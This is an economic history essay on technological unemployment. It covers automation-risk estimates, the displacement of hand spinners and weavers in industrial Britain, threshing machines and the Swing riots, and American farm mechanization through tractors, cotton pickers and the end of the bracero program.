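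Later researchers objected to treating everyone in an occupation alike. Suppose 200 of 1,000 bookkeepers only enter figures, while the rest also advise clients and negotiate with suppliers. If bookkeeping scores above the threshold, Frey and Osborne's method counts all 1,000 as at high risk. A method based on what individual workers do might count only the 200. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used such a method in 2016, with survey data on workers' tasks, and found 9 percent of American jobs at high risk. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini used a related method in 2018 and found 14 percent across 32 countries. Both teams corrected how the 47 percent was calculated but still relied on Frey and Osborne's original expert judgments about what machines could do. If those judgments were wrong, the lower estimates would be wrong too.

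The ranking of occupations by automation risk has held up better than the headline warning of job loss. In a 2021 OECD study, Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez followed employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Total employment rose in every country. Employment grew by about 6 percent in the occupations at high risk and 18 percent in those at low risk. In 2022, Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined occupations often cited as threatened and found little sign that job losses were speeding up in general.

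Outcomes varied widely by occupation. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99 percent probability of being automated, and more than half of American telemarketing jobs have disappeared since 2012. Accountants, at 94 percent, and restaurant cooks, at 96 percent, have become more numerous. Frey and Osborne also gave heavy-truck drivers a 79 percent probability.

Official forecasters have also underestimated job losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of bank tellers would barely change between 2012 and 2022, but it fell by about a third. Frey and Osborne had given tellers a 98 percent probability of automation. Anyone who dismissed their list because the 47 percent figure sounded absurd would have missed a useful warning for tellers.

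Their forecast covers the two decades to 2033, and the second may not resemble the first. In their model, originality, artistic skill and persuasion protected a job from machines. Computers now write, draw and argue well enough to make that assumption doubtful, and some occupations rated safe in 2013 may no longer be. When the audience at his 2026 talk asked how much displacement AI had caused so far, Hurst said not much yet, but warned that the data lag.

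## What did textile machinery do to workers in the Industrial Revolution?

Historians disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution caused large-scale technological unemployment, and much of the disagreement depends on whether they count women's work. Mokyr and colleagues hold that it did not. Schneider (*Past & Present*, 2026) argues that it did, and that economists missed this unemployment partly because most of the people who lost work were women spinning yarn at home.

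Hand spinners drew out wool, cotton or flax and twisted it into yarn on a wheel. Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 percent of the population, did this work around 1770. Nearly all were women, with some children. The historian Craig Muldrew had earlier suggested perhaps 10 percent for England. By either estimate, spinning was probably the largest source of employment outside farming. According to Burnette, supplying one hand-loom weaver could take as many as ten spinners.

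Most spinners also did other work. A merchant delivered the fiber and paid for the yarn by the piece, and when he brought no fiber, they had no spinning to do. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, compare this to a zero-hours contract. Women often stopped spinning at harvest time and spun most in winter, when there was little farm work. So the work of 700,000 spinners amounted to fewer than 700,000 full-time jobs, but it brought in money in the months when many families had little other income.

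### A hundredfold rise in output

Three machines of the 1760s and 1770s ended this. Humphries and Schneider (2021), in *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work*, explain what each one did. The spinning jenny let one worker make several threads at once. The spinning frame ran on water power instead of muscle, and the mule made yarn fine enough for better cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, give the labor needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton:

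| Method | Hours of work |
|---|---|
| By hand, early 1700s | over 50,000 |
| Samuel Crompton's mule, 1780 | 2,000 |
| Mule with 100 spindles, about 1790 | 1,000 |
| Power-assisted mule, about 1795 | 300 |

Schneider estimates that output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Britain would have had to sell more than a hundred times as much yarn to keep the same number of spinners employed. Cotton sales grew enormously, but from a small base, and most spinners in 1770 worked with wool or flax, which machines took over later.

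By the 1851 census, less than 1 percent of the population worked in factory jobs that the new machines had directly created, and men and boys held more than half of those jobs. Women's factory jobs therefore replaced less than half a percentage point of the original 8 percent. Schneider concludes that about 7.5 percent of the population would have needed some other kind of work.

### Measuring unemployment without unemployment statistics

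Some of the women displaced by the machines surely found other work. Nobody surveyed the labor force at the time, so Schneider collected more than 200 written sources that describe what work women could get and where. Schneider's *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), an earlier working paper on the same subject, uses more than 2,200 observations from social commentators, county surveys of farming and parish officials.

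Three of the sources cover many places. Arthur Young, a writer on farming, toured England three times around 1770 and published his observations along with reports from correspondents. Work for women was widely available, and more than half of the places he gave information on had spinning. In 1797 Frederick Eden published a survey of the poor that covered fewer places, and only a handful of them had little or only seasonal work for women. In the early 1830s, a royal commission on the poor laws (the system of local relief for people in need) sent questions to parishes across England and Wales. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 percent reported none. Nineteen percent, including some of the 34 percent, described the work as seasonal.

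The parishes that replied in the 1830s might have been poorer than the places Young chose to visit, so Schneider matched places that appear in both sources. Around 1770, all of them had work for women, only one had little or irregular work, and more than 40 percent had spinning. By 1834, none reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work for women, and more than 20 percent reported seasonal work.

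The replies are still much weaker evidence than a labor survey. Each reply describes a place, so a village of 200 counts as much as a town of 5,000, and "little work" might mean ten idle women or a hundred. Most of the roughly 15,000 parishes in England and Wales did not reply, and officials worried about the cost of relief may have been the most eager to reply. The commissioners were also investigating poverty, which encouraged people to talk about what had gone wrong. Schneider acknowledges that nobody can say exactly how many women the machines left unemployed.

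A woman who was spinning at thirty when Young visited would have been over ninety in 1834, so the parish officials were mostly describing her daughters and granddaughters, who would have spun if there had still been spinning to do. Their replies are therefore better evidence about women who would have taken up spinning than about those who already spun for a living. Schneider has no source that follows individual spinners after they lost their work.

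### Was it the machines?

Other things besides machinery changed between 1770 and 1834. As landowners enclosed common land, many women lost the grazing, small plots and firewood that had helped to support their families. The introduction to *Women workers and the Industrial Revolution, 1750-1850*, Ivy Pinchbeck's 1930 history, describes gangs of women going from parish to parish looking for temporary farm work. Humphries and Schneider acknowledge that grain farms needed fewer workers at about the same time as spinning disappeared. After the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, grain prices fell and discharged soldiers came home looking for work. The population was also growing, so more people competed for work.

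Eden's survey is evidence against blaming the machines alone. By 1797 machines had already displaced many cotton spinners, but Eden found few places short of work for women. Wool and flax spinners, who were more numerous, may still have had their jobs, and the war may have kept up demand for labor. But the survey also fits the view that most of the damage came after 1815 and began on farms.

Two details suggest that the loss of spinning helped put women out of work. Several parishes mentioned it to the commissioners without being asked. Women also now had nothing to do in the months without farm work, which was when they used to spin. A slump in farming explains why they had less work in summer, but not why they had stopped earning money in winter.

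When Mokyr and colleagues discuss displaced workers, they name weavers and knitters but not spinners. Schneider and Vipond trace this omission through a century of debate about British living standards. J. H. Clapham, an optimist, wrote in 1926 that other rural work had replaced spinning, but offered no evidence. Max Hartwell, another optimist, later conceded "pockets of underemployment". In the 1980s Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson dismissed the idea that unemployment had significantly held down living standards, but they looked mainly at men.

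The best evidence for the optimists is total employment. The Economist argued in 2026 that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and that unemployment generally stayed modest. The population grew nearly threefold over the same period, so jobs roughly kept pace with people even as the economy mechanized. But the national total could grow while hundreds of thousands of women in farming counties lost their winter earnings, especially since counts of workers often missed women who worked part-time at home.

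Machines certainly wiped out hand spinning, and there is strong evidence that many women found no comparable work. Because technological unemployment includes underemployment, hand spinners are a large example of it. It is much less certain how much of the hardship in 1834 came from the spinning machines and how much from farming, and we can't tell from the parish replies.

### Why spinners did not follow the work

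Factory spinning paid about twice as much in the 1790s as hand spinning had typically paid over the century. But there were far fewer factory jobs, and the first mills stood beside fast rivers in the Peak District and Lancashire, while women had spun by hand in villages all over Britain. A farm laborer's wife in Suffolk could not easily move to a mill, because mill owners wanted women and children and had little work for her husband. Many owners instead recruited orphans, who came without families, from the parish authorities. Later mills ran on steam and could be in towns, but they relied on men to operate the spinning mules.

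Cheap yarn greatly increased the demand for weaving, which people still did by hand at home. Acemoglu and Johnson describe thousands of people taking up weaving, including many former spinners, and they quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who wrote that it had "offered employment to any surplus labor from spinning." Some economists treat the mechanization of spinning as a success for workers mainly for this reason.

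The Hammonds' description is hard to believe for Britain as a whole. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) shows the number of weavers peaking at nearly a quarter of a million between about 1810 and 1820. Even if all of them had been former spinners, weaving would have absorbed only about a third of the 700,000 spinners. The real share was smaller, because many weavers were men and some had been weaving all along. The growth was also concentrated in the textile districts, so the description may well be right for Lancashire, where spinners had looms nearby, but it cannot be right for most of the rural south.

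Humphries and Schneider argue that the state tolerated the loss of women's work partly because spinning machines had also raised the earnings of male weavers. Spinners in Lancashire petitioned Parliament, which investigated their distress in 1780 but neither restricted the machines nor helped the unemployed. A pamphlet published the same year proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers, and Schneider thinks this may have been the first proposal for an automation tax.

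When families lost their income from spinning, they had to depend on men's wages, which were not yet high enough to support a household. Many turned to parish relief, and observers at the time blamed the loss of spinning for part of its soaring cost. Historians have usually explained the male-breadwinner family as a choice people made once men earned more. Humphries and Schneider think it was forced on many families, because spinning disappeared before men's wages rose. This is harder to establish than the loss of the jobs themselves, because other things also kept women out of paid work. Schneider observes that women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

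### The hand-loom weavers

Mechanization brought weavers a boom and then a collapse. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about as much as a building laborer. Allen estimates weavers' later incomes by subtracting the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's costs from the price of a standard piece of cloth, then multiplying by the number of pieces a good weaver could make in a week. By this measure, weavers began to earn more than laborers in the late 1790s and did so for most of the next twenty years.

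Hand weavers' high earnings helped bring about the power loom, which replaced them. Edmund Cartwright had patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 trying unsuccessfully to make it profitable. William Horrocks's loom of 1803 was the first to succeed commercially, although its shuttle crossed the cloth only about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, while a good hand weaver managed 65.

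The power loom could compete because a factory ran for twelve to fourteen hours a day, while a weaver at home worked for about nine and a half. Factory owners also hired women for less than a hand-loom weaver earned. And a new machine that prepared the yarn beforehand let one weaver, with an assistant, tend two looms. Over a thirteen-hour day, two of Horrocks's looms could make about 50% more cloth than a good hand weaver. By 1836 looms ran at about 100 shuttle crossings a minute, and the advantage was roughly fourfold.

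Allen argues that if weavers' wages had been lower, a loom would have had to be much better to be worth using, and inventors might not have paid to develop one. On this account, the first wave of machines created well-paid hand work, and the high pay then made that work worth mechanizing. Workers whose jobs survive because a machine has made them more valuable may therefore keep those jobs only temporarily.

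Adjusted for prices, hand-loom weavers' wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to Acemoglu and Johnson. They attribute the collapse to automation, but the timing suggests that power looms explain only part of it, since few firms had installed them by 1820. Even in 1829, hand-loom weavers outnumbered power-loom workers by four to one, according to Economic Historian's *A Myth of Machines*. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so good wages had attracted many people, and the trade was probably overcrowded before power looms became common. Better looms then kept pushing down the price of cloth, which left the weavers no chance of recovering.

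Weavers' employment fell later than their pay. In 1820 the number of weavers was still close to its peak, so anyone who looked only at that number would have thought the trade was thriving. Weavers kept working for less and less because they had few other jobs to go to, whereas spinners had mostly lost their work.

Mokyr and colleagues call the weavers' decline "by and large a one-generation affair". The weavers' children could work in the mills or train as engineers and telegraph operators, and after 1840 more people could emigrate to North America. This was good for people entering the workforce, but a weaver who was thirty in 1815 faced the decline for the rest of his working life.

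### Engels' pause

In the mid-nineteenth century, Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, contrasted the weavers' rising wages after the jenny with the misery of those he later saw in Manchester (IMF, 2025). Allen (2009) used the term "Engels' pause" for a much broader pattern, in which British output per worker grew for several decades while real wages hardly did. In his figures, output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, and real wages rose 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages 123 percent.

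The 12 percent comes from an index by the economic historian Charles Feinstein. Mokyr and colleagues report that Feinstein found almost no growth in wages before 1815, and a total increase of less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. Other indexes show larger gains. Lindert and Williamson estimated in 1983 that workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Researchers have to decide from patchy records which trades to include and how much people spent on bread, rent and clothing. Small differences in these choices, compounded over decades, can make a pause in wage growth appear or disappear.

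The Economist objects on different grounds. It accepts that wages grew slowly during the pause, but says they had grown no faster in the half-century before, and blames slow productivity growth as steam power gradually spread. Steam supplied only about 160,000 horsepower in all of Britain in 1830, which is a good reason not to blame machines for every year of stagnant pay. But the slow spread of steam does not explain why wages grew so much less than output, which is the more important part of Allen's claim. War and bad harvests also made food expensive for much of the period, so part of that gap may have had little to do with technology.

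Those who accept the gap disagree about its cause. Allen argues that the new technology needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce. Profits rose, owners reinvested them, and wages caught up only after enough capital had accumulated. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the kind of technology and on political power. They think industry created few new tasks for workers before the railways of the 1830s, and that such tasks became widespread only after about 1850. Fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, so they could do little to claim a share of the gains. Both explanations fit the rise in wages after 1840 or 1850, because capital, new kinds of work and workers' political rights all grew in the same decades.

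In the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* (2026), Sarah O'Connor doubts that wage data from this period are much use for predicting the effects of AI, because they are unreliable and Britain then had no modern welfare state or legal trade unions. She also points out that many of the fiercest conflicts were about health, hours, child labor and independence. A wage index would record a factory worker's raise but not the longer, more dangerous working day that might come with it.

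Wage indexes also omit people who lose their work. If food prices stay the same and a laborer's weekly pay rises from 10 to 11 shillings, but his wife loses the 2 shillings a week she earned by spinning, an index of men's wages rises by 10 percent while the family's income falls by 8 percent. Schneider therefore argues that estimates of living standards in the Industrial Revolution must include unemployment. Counting it would make the period before 1840 look worse for many rural families, even on the more optimistic wage figures.

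## What did farm machinery do to farm workers?

Farming employed about two in five American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than one in fifty today. Other industries eventually employed nearly everyone who would once have farmed, so people often cite farming as proof that mechanization turns out well. But total employment doesn't show what happened to the farmers and farmhands of the time.

For much of American history, farming's share of employment fell while the number of people on farms rose. Boone and Wilse-Samson, in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*, date the peak of the farm population to about 1916. Until then, farming's share fell mainly because other work grew faster. After that, the number of people on farms fell too. Figures in Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) imply that the number of farm workers fell from about 13.4 million in 1910 to 7.1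 million in 1960.

Farming is a severe case because people buy little more food when it gets cheaper. A family that pays half as much for flour will spend most of the savings on something else. The price elasticity of demand for food is far below 1. By Bessen's formula, higher output per worker therefore means fewer farm workers, unless a growing population or new exports raise demand enough to offset this.

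Tractors also increased the food supply by replacing horses and mules. Olmstead and Rhode report that these animals consumed the output of 93 million acres of American cropland in 1915 and only 5 million in 1960. Farmers used most of the freed land to grow crops for people, which almost surely lowered the prices all farmers received, including those who never bought a tractor. In 1937 the economists Altschul and Strauss blamed the long farm depression of the 1920s and 1930s on inelastic demand combined with a rapid expansion of production, which they attributed mainly to mechanization.

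### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm machines had caused trouble in England a century earlier. Through the winter, laborers there threshed in barns, beating the crop with flails to loosen the grain from the husks. This work provided up to half of a rural laborer's winter income before mechanization. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but it spread slowly until cheaper and more reliable models appeared after 1810. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold. Women and boys could operate the machines, so they created no skilled occupation for the men who had used flails. Many of these men's families had also recently lost women's winter income from spinning.

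In August 1830 laborers in Kent began to riot, and the unrest spread across 45 counties. Over two years there were more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. People attributed them to a mythical leader called Captain Swing. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

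Laborers had other reasons to riot in 1830. The weather was bad, the harvest was poor, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines were more than the convenient target that Mokyr and colleagues describe. To find out which parishes had the machines, they searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, usually because a farm with one was for sale or a manufacturer was listing its customers. They added machines from official surveys of farming. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of the rest.

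The machines also seem to have increased unemployment in winter, when men used to thresh. Caprettini and Voth report winter unemployment of 7.6 percent where the machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere, with no difference in summer. These figures are probably mislabeled and measure the rise in unemployment from summer to winter, because the article's summary statistics put average winter unemployment at 12.8 percent and the average rise at 5.5 points. The difference is about two percentage points either way. The data come from roughly 600 parishes that answered the poor-law commissioners in 1834, so they have the same weaknesses as the replies that Schneider used to study women's work.

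Comparing parishes with and without machines could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected unrest, which would understate the machines' effect. Or the parishes that adopted machines may have been more prone to riot for some other reason, which would overstate it. Caprettini and Voth therefore used the share of heavy clay soil in each parish, which predated the machines, as an instrumental variable. Wheat was the only grain that the early machines could thresh profitably, and British farmers preferred to sow it on lighter soils, so parishes with more heavy clay grew less wheat and had fewer machines.

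Allowing for population, distance from the first riot and other differences, a parish with only heavy soil had about 0.034 fewer recorded machines and about 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, each machine accounts for about 6.4 riots (0.218 ÷ 0.034). The simple comparison between parishes gives about 0.4 riots per machine.

Caprettini and Voth explain this large gap partly by farmers' caution and partly by poor records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned the machines in only 36 of them. Many parishes counted as having no machines therefore did have them, which makes the two groups look more alike than they were and pulls the simple estimate toward zero.

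But missing machines also inflate the larger estimate, 6.4 riots per recorded machine. If the sources recorded only one machine in nine everywhere, that would be about 0.7 riots per actual machine. The 6.4 also can't be right for the whole country. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.308 riots. At 6.4 riots per machine, those machines would account for about 0.4 riots, more than took place.

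The method also requires that soil had no other connection to unrest. Farmers in wheat districts might have treated their laborers differently for reasons unrelated to machines. But Caprettini and Voth found that heavy soil was unrelated to poor relief, population density, the share of people working in farming, or riots before 1830. The last check is useful but not very powerful, because they could locate only 679 arson and machine attacks in the seven decades before the Swing riots. Overall, there is good evidence that threshing machines helped cause the riots, but much weaker evidence about how many riots each machine caused.

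Laborers rioted less over machines where they could find other work. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centers. In the nearer half, the association between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the farther half. They argue that laborers near a growing town could leave, while those in remote villages could only stay and protest. The association was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, since families there had no cow or sheep to fall back on. The soil instrument is too weak to use on half the sample, so these results are simple correlations and less certain than the main result.

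### How much labor did tractors save?

The tractor had a larger effect than the threshing machine, but it took decades to spread. The gasoline tractors of the early 1900s were huge, and useful for plowing but not for weeding between rows of growing crops. The Bull of 1913 was the first small tractor, and Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first mass-produced one. The Farmall of 1924 could work among growing corn or cotton. Rubber tires, which arrived on new models in 1932, made tractors better at hauling and easier to move between scattered fields.

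Olmstead and Rhode measure the tractor's progress in two ways, by the share of farms that had one and by tractors' share of the pulling power on American farms:

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | 11% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 65% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72.3% | 97% |

The two measures differ because large farms bought tractors first. In 1940 tractors were still in the minority by the first measure, but by the second they had already taken over most of the pulling work. The second is probably a better guide to how much farm work had changed, since a large farm employs more people than a small one. Most farmers who bought tractors also kept their horses for a while. In 1940 about four-fifths of farms with tractors still had horses or mules.

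Olmstead and Rhode begin their estimate of the labor saved with figures from the US Department of Agriculture. The department calculated that by 1944 the tractor was saving 940 million hours a year in field work and another 760 million in caring for animals, compared with about 1920. Nearly half the saving therefore came from no longer having to feed, clean and harness horses.

Estimates for later years rest on assumptions, because tractors spread along with combines, corn pickers, hay balers and other machines that worked best with a tractor. The calculation compares the labor that the crops of 1959 would have needed at 1944 rates with the labor farmers actually used. If tractors account for three-quarters of the savings before harvest and none at harvest, they saved a further 1.74 billion hours a year. On more generous assumptions, the figure is 2.65 billion.

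The cautious estimate puts the total at 3.44 billion hours saved a year by 1960, equal to the work of about 1.7 million full-time workers. That is 24 percent of the people then working on farms, and 27 percent of the decline in farm employment since 1910. The generous estimate implies about 2.2 million workers, or roughly a third of the decline. Even by that estimate, most of the decline had other causes, such as other machines, better seeds and fertilizer, and better-paid work in towns.

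Much of the time tractors saved belonged to farmers and their families, so saving hours did not always mean dismissing workers. These families may have been happy to stop getting up early to feed a team of horses. But tractors also let farmers hire less help, which studies at the time found to be one of their main attractions. A farmer with a tractor could also work more land. In North and South Dakota, 44 percent of farmers who bought one expanded their farms, by an average of 139 acres. Total farmland was growing little, so many of those acres must have come from other farmers. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that without the tractor the United States would have had at least 956,000 more farms in 1960.

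Tractors also created factory jobs. By 1939 the tractor industry employed more wage earners than the rest of the farm equipment industry. These jobs were a form of reinstatement, but a job in an Illinois tractor plant was little help to a middle-aged farmhand in North Dakota unless he could move there and get it.

### Farm workers and their children

*Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy* (Eisner, 2021) uses linked census data to follow individual men in ten Midwestern states from 1910, when there were almost no tractors, to 1930 or 1940.

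Richer or better-run farms may have bought tractors first, so Eisner used the crops that each county grew in 1910 as an instrument. Early tractors rode too low to pass over rows of corn. By one estimate from the time, they could do 77 percent of the tasks in growing small grains such as wheat, but only 38 percent of the tasks in growing row crops. Counties that already grew a lot of wheat, rye and hay were therefore likely to get more tractors, for reasons that had little to do with how good their farmers were.

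Men who worked in farming in 1910 were less likely to have a job in 1930 if their county adopted more tractors. Compared with men in other work in the same county, one more tractor per 100 acres lowered their chance of employment by about 16 percentage points and raised their chance of being out of the labor force (neither working nor looking for work) by 19 points. One tractor per 100 acres is a large difference, though. A county with ten percentage points more of its farmland in small grains got only about 0.026 more tractors per 100 acres by 1930, which implies a fall in employment of about 0.4 points. The affected men were no more likely than others to have moved away.

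Among boys who were under 18 in 1910 and had jobs in 1930, by contrast, one more tractor per 100 acres raised farm boys' likelihood of working in farming by about 38 percentage points relative to other boys in the county. By 1940, farm boys were also less likely than other boys to have left the county. Eisner concludes that tractors changed the skills that farming required, and that older workers struggled to adapt while their children learned the new skills as they grew up. In the terms used earlier, the job losses fell on incumbents, while entrants found work.

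This fits the idea that people adjust to new technology between generations rather than during their own careers, but there is a more cheerful interpretation of the data. A farmer of fifty with a tractor and a grown son might retire early and let the son run the farm. The census would record him as out of the labor force, just like a farmhand nobody would hire. It is also unclear whether the sons were better off. By 1940 the farm boys from counties with more tractors had less schooling and lower wages than other boys, but they were more likely to have income besides wages. Farmers live mostly on what they sell, which the census did not measure well.

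Eisner also reports problems with the method. Using wheat, rye and hay as separate instruments should give similar answers, but statistical tests often reject this. When Eisner ran the same analysis on men followed from 1900 to 1910, before tractors could have affected them, it still showed sizable effects on employment. The counties that later adopted tractors were evidently already changing in ways the method does not fully account for. The effect on adult farm workers also shrank to about 4 points by 1940, perhaps because some of the older men had died.

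*Have Robots Taken All of Our Jobs Before?* (Eisner, 2019), an earlier version of the research, estimated that for every farm resident exposed to tractors in 1910, 0.4 had moved off the farm by 1930 and 0.5 by 1940, while manufacturing gained 0.2 jobs. The later version found no sign that tractors made farm workers leave their counties, and found that farm children were more likely to stay in farming. These findings can partly be reconciled. A county's farm population can shrink because fewer people arrive or are born there, even if the 1910 residents stay, and people can leave a farm without leaving the county. Still, anyone who cites this research as evidence that tractors moved farm workers into factories is relying on the earlier version.

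French (2022), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, studied farm machinery of all kinds across the United States over the same period, between 1910 and 1920, and separated people who owned or ran farms from people who worked on them for wages. French measured mechanization by the growth in the value of equipment per acre and used the ruggedness of the land as an instrument, since large machines are hard to use on steep or uneven fields. Rugged counties were about as productive per farm worker as smooth ones in 1900 but had fallen behind by 1920.

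In counties that mechanized one standard deviation faster, farm workers overall were 4 percentage points more likely to have left farming by 1920. Wage workers were 10 points more likely to have left, while farmers and their families saw no significant displacement. Most of the wage workers who left farming stayed in the same county, and they tended to take worse-paid occupations than people leaving farming usually did. They were as literate as those who left farming in less mechanized counties, so French doubts that they were simply less able, though literacy is a crude measure of ability.

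The effects carried over to their sons. By 1940, farmers' sons from mechanizing counties earned higher wages outside farming than those from elsewhere. Among sons whose fathers had been farm wage workers and had left farming, those from mechanizing counties earned less. This second result is less secure because it covers only families whose fathers left, and mechanization influenced which fathers left.

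Eisner found lower wages for farmers' sons, while French found higher ones. However, French measured wages outside farming, and Eisner's average also includes sons who stayed on farms and earned little in wages. The two studies agree more about adults. Both found that mechanization pushed some of them out of their work and did not make them more likely to move somewhere with better opportunities. French's results suggest that Eisner's category of "farm workers" combines two groups that fared very differently, farmers who owned tractors and the laborers they no longer needed to hire.

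French also modeled the gains and losses. In the model, mechanization left 84 percent of people better off over their lifetimes and 16 percent worse off, and the losses came to 11 percent of the total gains. If that is right, the winners could have compensated the losers and kept most of their gains. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how people choose occupations, as well as on the census evidence, and are much less certain than the finding that wage workers left farming.

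### What if the factories are not hiring?

Boone and Wilse-Samson show that the American farm population fell from 32 million to 30.5 million between 1920 and 1927, then grew by 2 million between 1930 and 1933. Industry was shrinking in the early 1930s, so people who lost jobs in towns moved to farms, and fewer farm people left for the cities. This differs from the usual account of farm mechanization, in which machines release workers from farms and growing industries hire them.

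People moving to the countryside settled more often in places with poorer land, less equipment and lower output per person. Boone and Wilse-Samson compared rural counties by the average slope of their land, because flat land suits large machines. They used county figures and linked census records for more than nine million men. A county with an average slope ten percentage points steeper had a farm population about 5 percent larger by 1935 than it would otherwise have had.

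The migrants seem to have moved to hilly counties mainly for food and shelter. Farm families there grew more vegetables for themselves, but farmers did not hire more workers. Many of the migrants were probably returning to relatives, since people who moved to farms often went back to the state where they were born.

Flatter, more mechanized counties lost people instead. Farm residents there were more likely to leave the county during the crisis but no more likely to leave farming, and many went to other farms. Tenants were more likely to leave than owners, which helps explain why people did not just stay on good land and grow their own food. Their landlords had more profitable uses for the land.

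Boone and Wilse-Samson compared hilly and flat counties in each decade from 1860 to 1940 and found that the hilly ones gained population relative to the flat ones only in the 1930s. Workers displaced from the same kind of farming had previously moved into industry, but now some went to subsistence farms. This shift was hard to see in national figures, which showed a growing farm population that could be mistaken for a recovery in farming.

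Machines were only part of the difference between flat and hilly counties. Flat counties also had larger farms that sold more of what they grew, so the collapse in crop prices may have hurt them more. Boone and Wilse-Samson got similar results after allowing for weather and the mix of crops, but they acknowledge that slope reflects a whole style of commercial farming, so they can't isolate the effect of one extra tractor. Their results agree with the evidence from England in 1830, where threshing machines led to less unrest near manufacturing towns than elsewhere. In both cases, what happened to displaced farm workers depended heavily on whether other employers wanted to hire them.

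### Did the cotton picker push workers out?

Farms can also mechanize because workers have already left. Cotton is the most disputed case. Manufacturers began making mechanical cotton pickers in large numbers in the late 1940s, and within about two decades machines had replaced nearly all hand picking in the United States, while huge numbers of people left the rural South. Planters may have bought machines and dismissed their workers, or workers may have left for better factory wages and planters bought machines because they could no longer find enough pickers. Hand picking would have declined in both cases, so its decline doesn't show which happened.

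The timing of migration favors the second explanation, at least for the earlier departures. The first wave of the Great Migration, in which Black southerners moved north and west, took place before the Depression, when no mechanical cotton pickers were on the market. Even tractors were rare, and in 1930 only between 2 and 6 percent of farms in the three southern census regions had one, according to Olmstead and Rhode. When northern factories stopped hiring, the migration slowed sharply. In the linked records that Boone and Wilse-Samson studied, more Black men moved from North to South than from South to North between 1935 and 1940. Two-thirds of the northern Black men who moved to farms in the early 1930s went to the South. People displaced by machines would have had less reason to go back.

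The Mississippi flood of 1927 provides a more direct test. Many Black workers left the Mississippi Delta after the flood, and the economists Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu found that farms there adopted more tractors after the workers had left. Francisco Alvarez-Cuadrado and Markus Poschke studied the long movement out of farming more generally and also concluded that the pull of jobs elsewhere had mattered more than the push from farms. Eisner cites both studies.

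Some people were also pushed off farms. During the Depression, farm population fell especially sharply in counties with many tenant farmers, and landlords forced some of those tenants to leave. Researchers have also linked federal payments to farmers for cutting production to people leaving the affected areas. After the war, tractors and cotton pickers spread through the South during the second wave of migration, so timing is much less useful for separating the causes.

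The two explanations are also compatible. Higher factory wages raise the cost of hiring cotton pickers, which makes a machine more worthwhile, much as hand-loom weavers' high pay did for the power loom. Once the machine is cheap enough, though, a planter may use it even where people still want to pick. Factory wages probably explain much of why southerners began to leave cotton, but the machine was a more serious threat to those still picking by hand in the 1950s, perhaps because they were too old to start again in Chicago.

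### When the government removed the workers

The end of the bracero program gives clearer evidence that a shortage of workers can lead farms to adopt machines. Under this agreement between the United States and Mexico, Mexican men, known as braceros, did seasonal work on American farms. The US government ended the program at the end of 1964, excluding almost half a million workers. It wanted to improve wages and employment for farm workers already in the country, and reasoned that with fewer workers available, growers would have to pay more and hire Americans.

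Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether removing braceros raised farm wages and domestic employment, as the policy intended. Some states had relied heavily on braceros and others had hardly used them, so the researchers measured how exposed each state was to their removal. If the policy had worked, both wages and employment should have risen more in the states that lost the most workers.

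Clemens and colleagues found no detectable effect on either. This doesn't prove that the effect was zero, and a state average could hide gains in particular places. But they could reject the wage increase that standard theory predicts when growers cannot change their methods. In fact, growers adopted techniques that needed less labor and switched to different crops.

Wages need not rise when workers become scarce. Suppose a grower employs 100 pickers at $10 a day and could replace half of them with a machine that costs $11 for each worker's daily output. The machine isn't worth buying while pickers earn $10. If 50 pickers leave, the grower might have to offer $15 to attract replacements, but the machine would do the same work for $11. The machine therefore limits how far wages can rise, even though it hasn't displaced any of the remaining pickers.

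In the bracero case, the braceros lost their jobs because government policy changed. Machines then took over work that might otherwise have gone to domestic workers, so the harm fell partly on people who never got a farm job or a raise. They would not be counted as victims of automation in official employment figures.

California's canning tomatoes are the best-known example. Engineers and plant breeders at the University of California, Davis developed a mechanical harvester and a tomato tough enough to withstand it. In 1964 workers picked nearly all of the crop by hand, but by the end of the decade machines picked nearly all of it. The harvester was on sale before the bracero program ended, but few growers bought one while they could still hire braceros.

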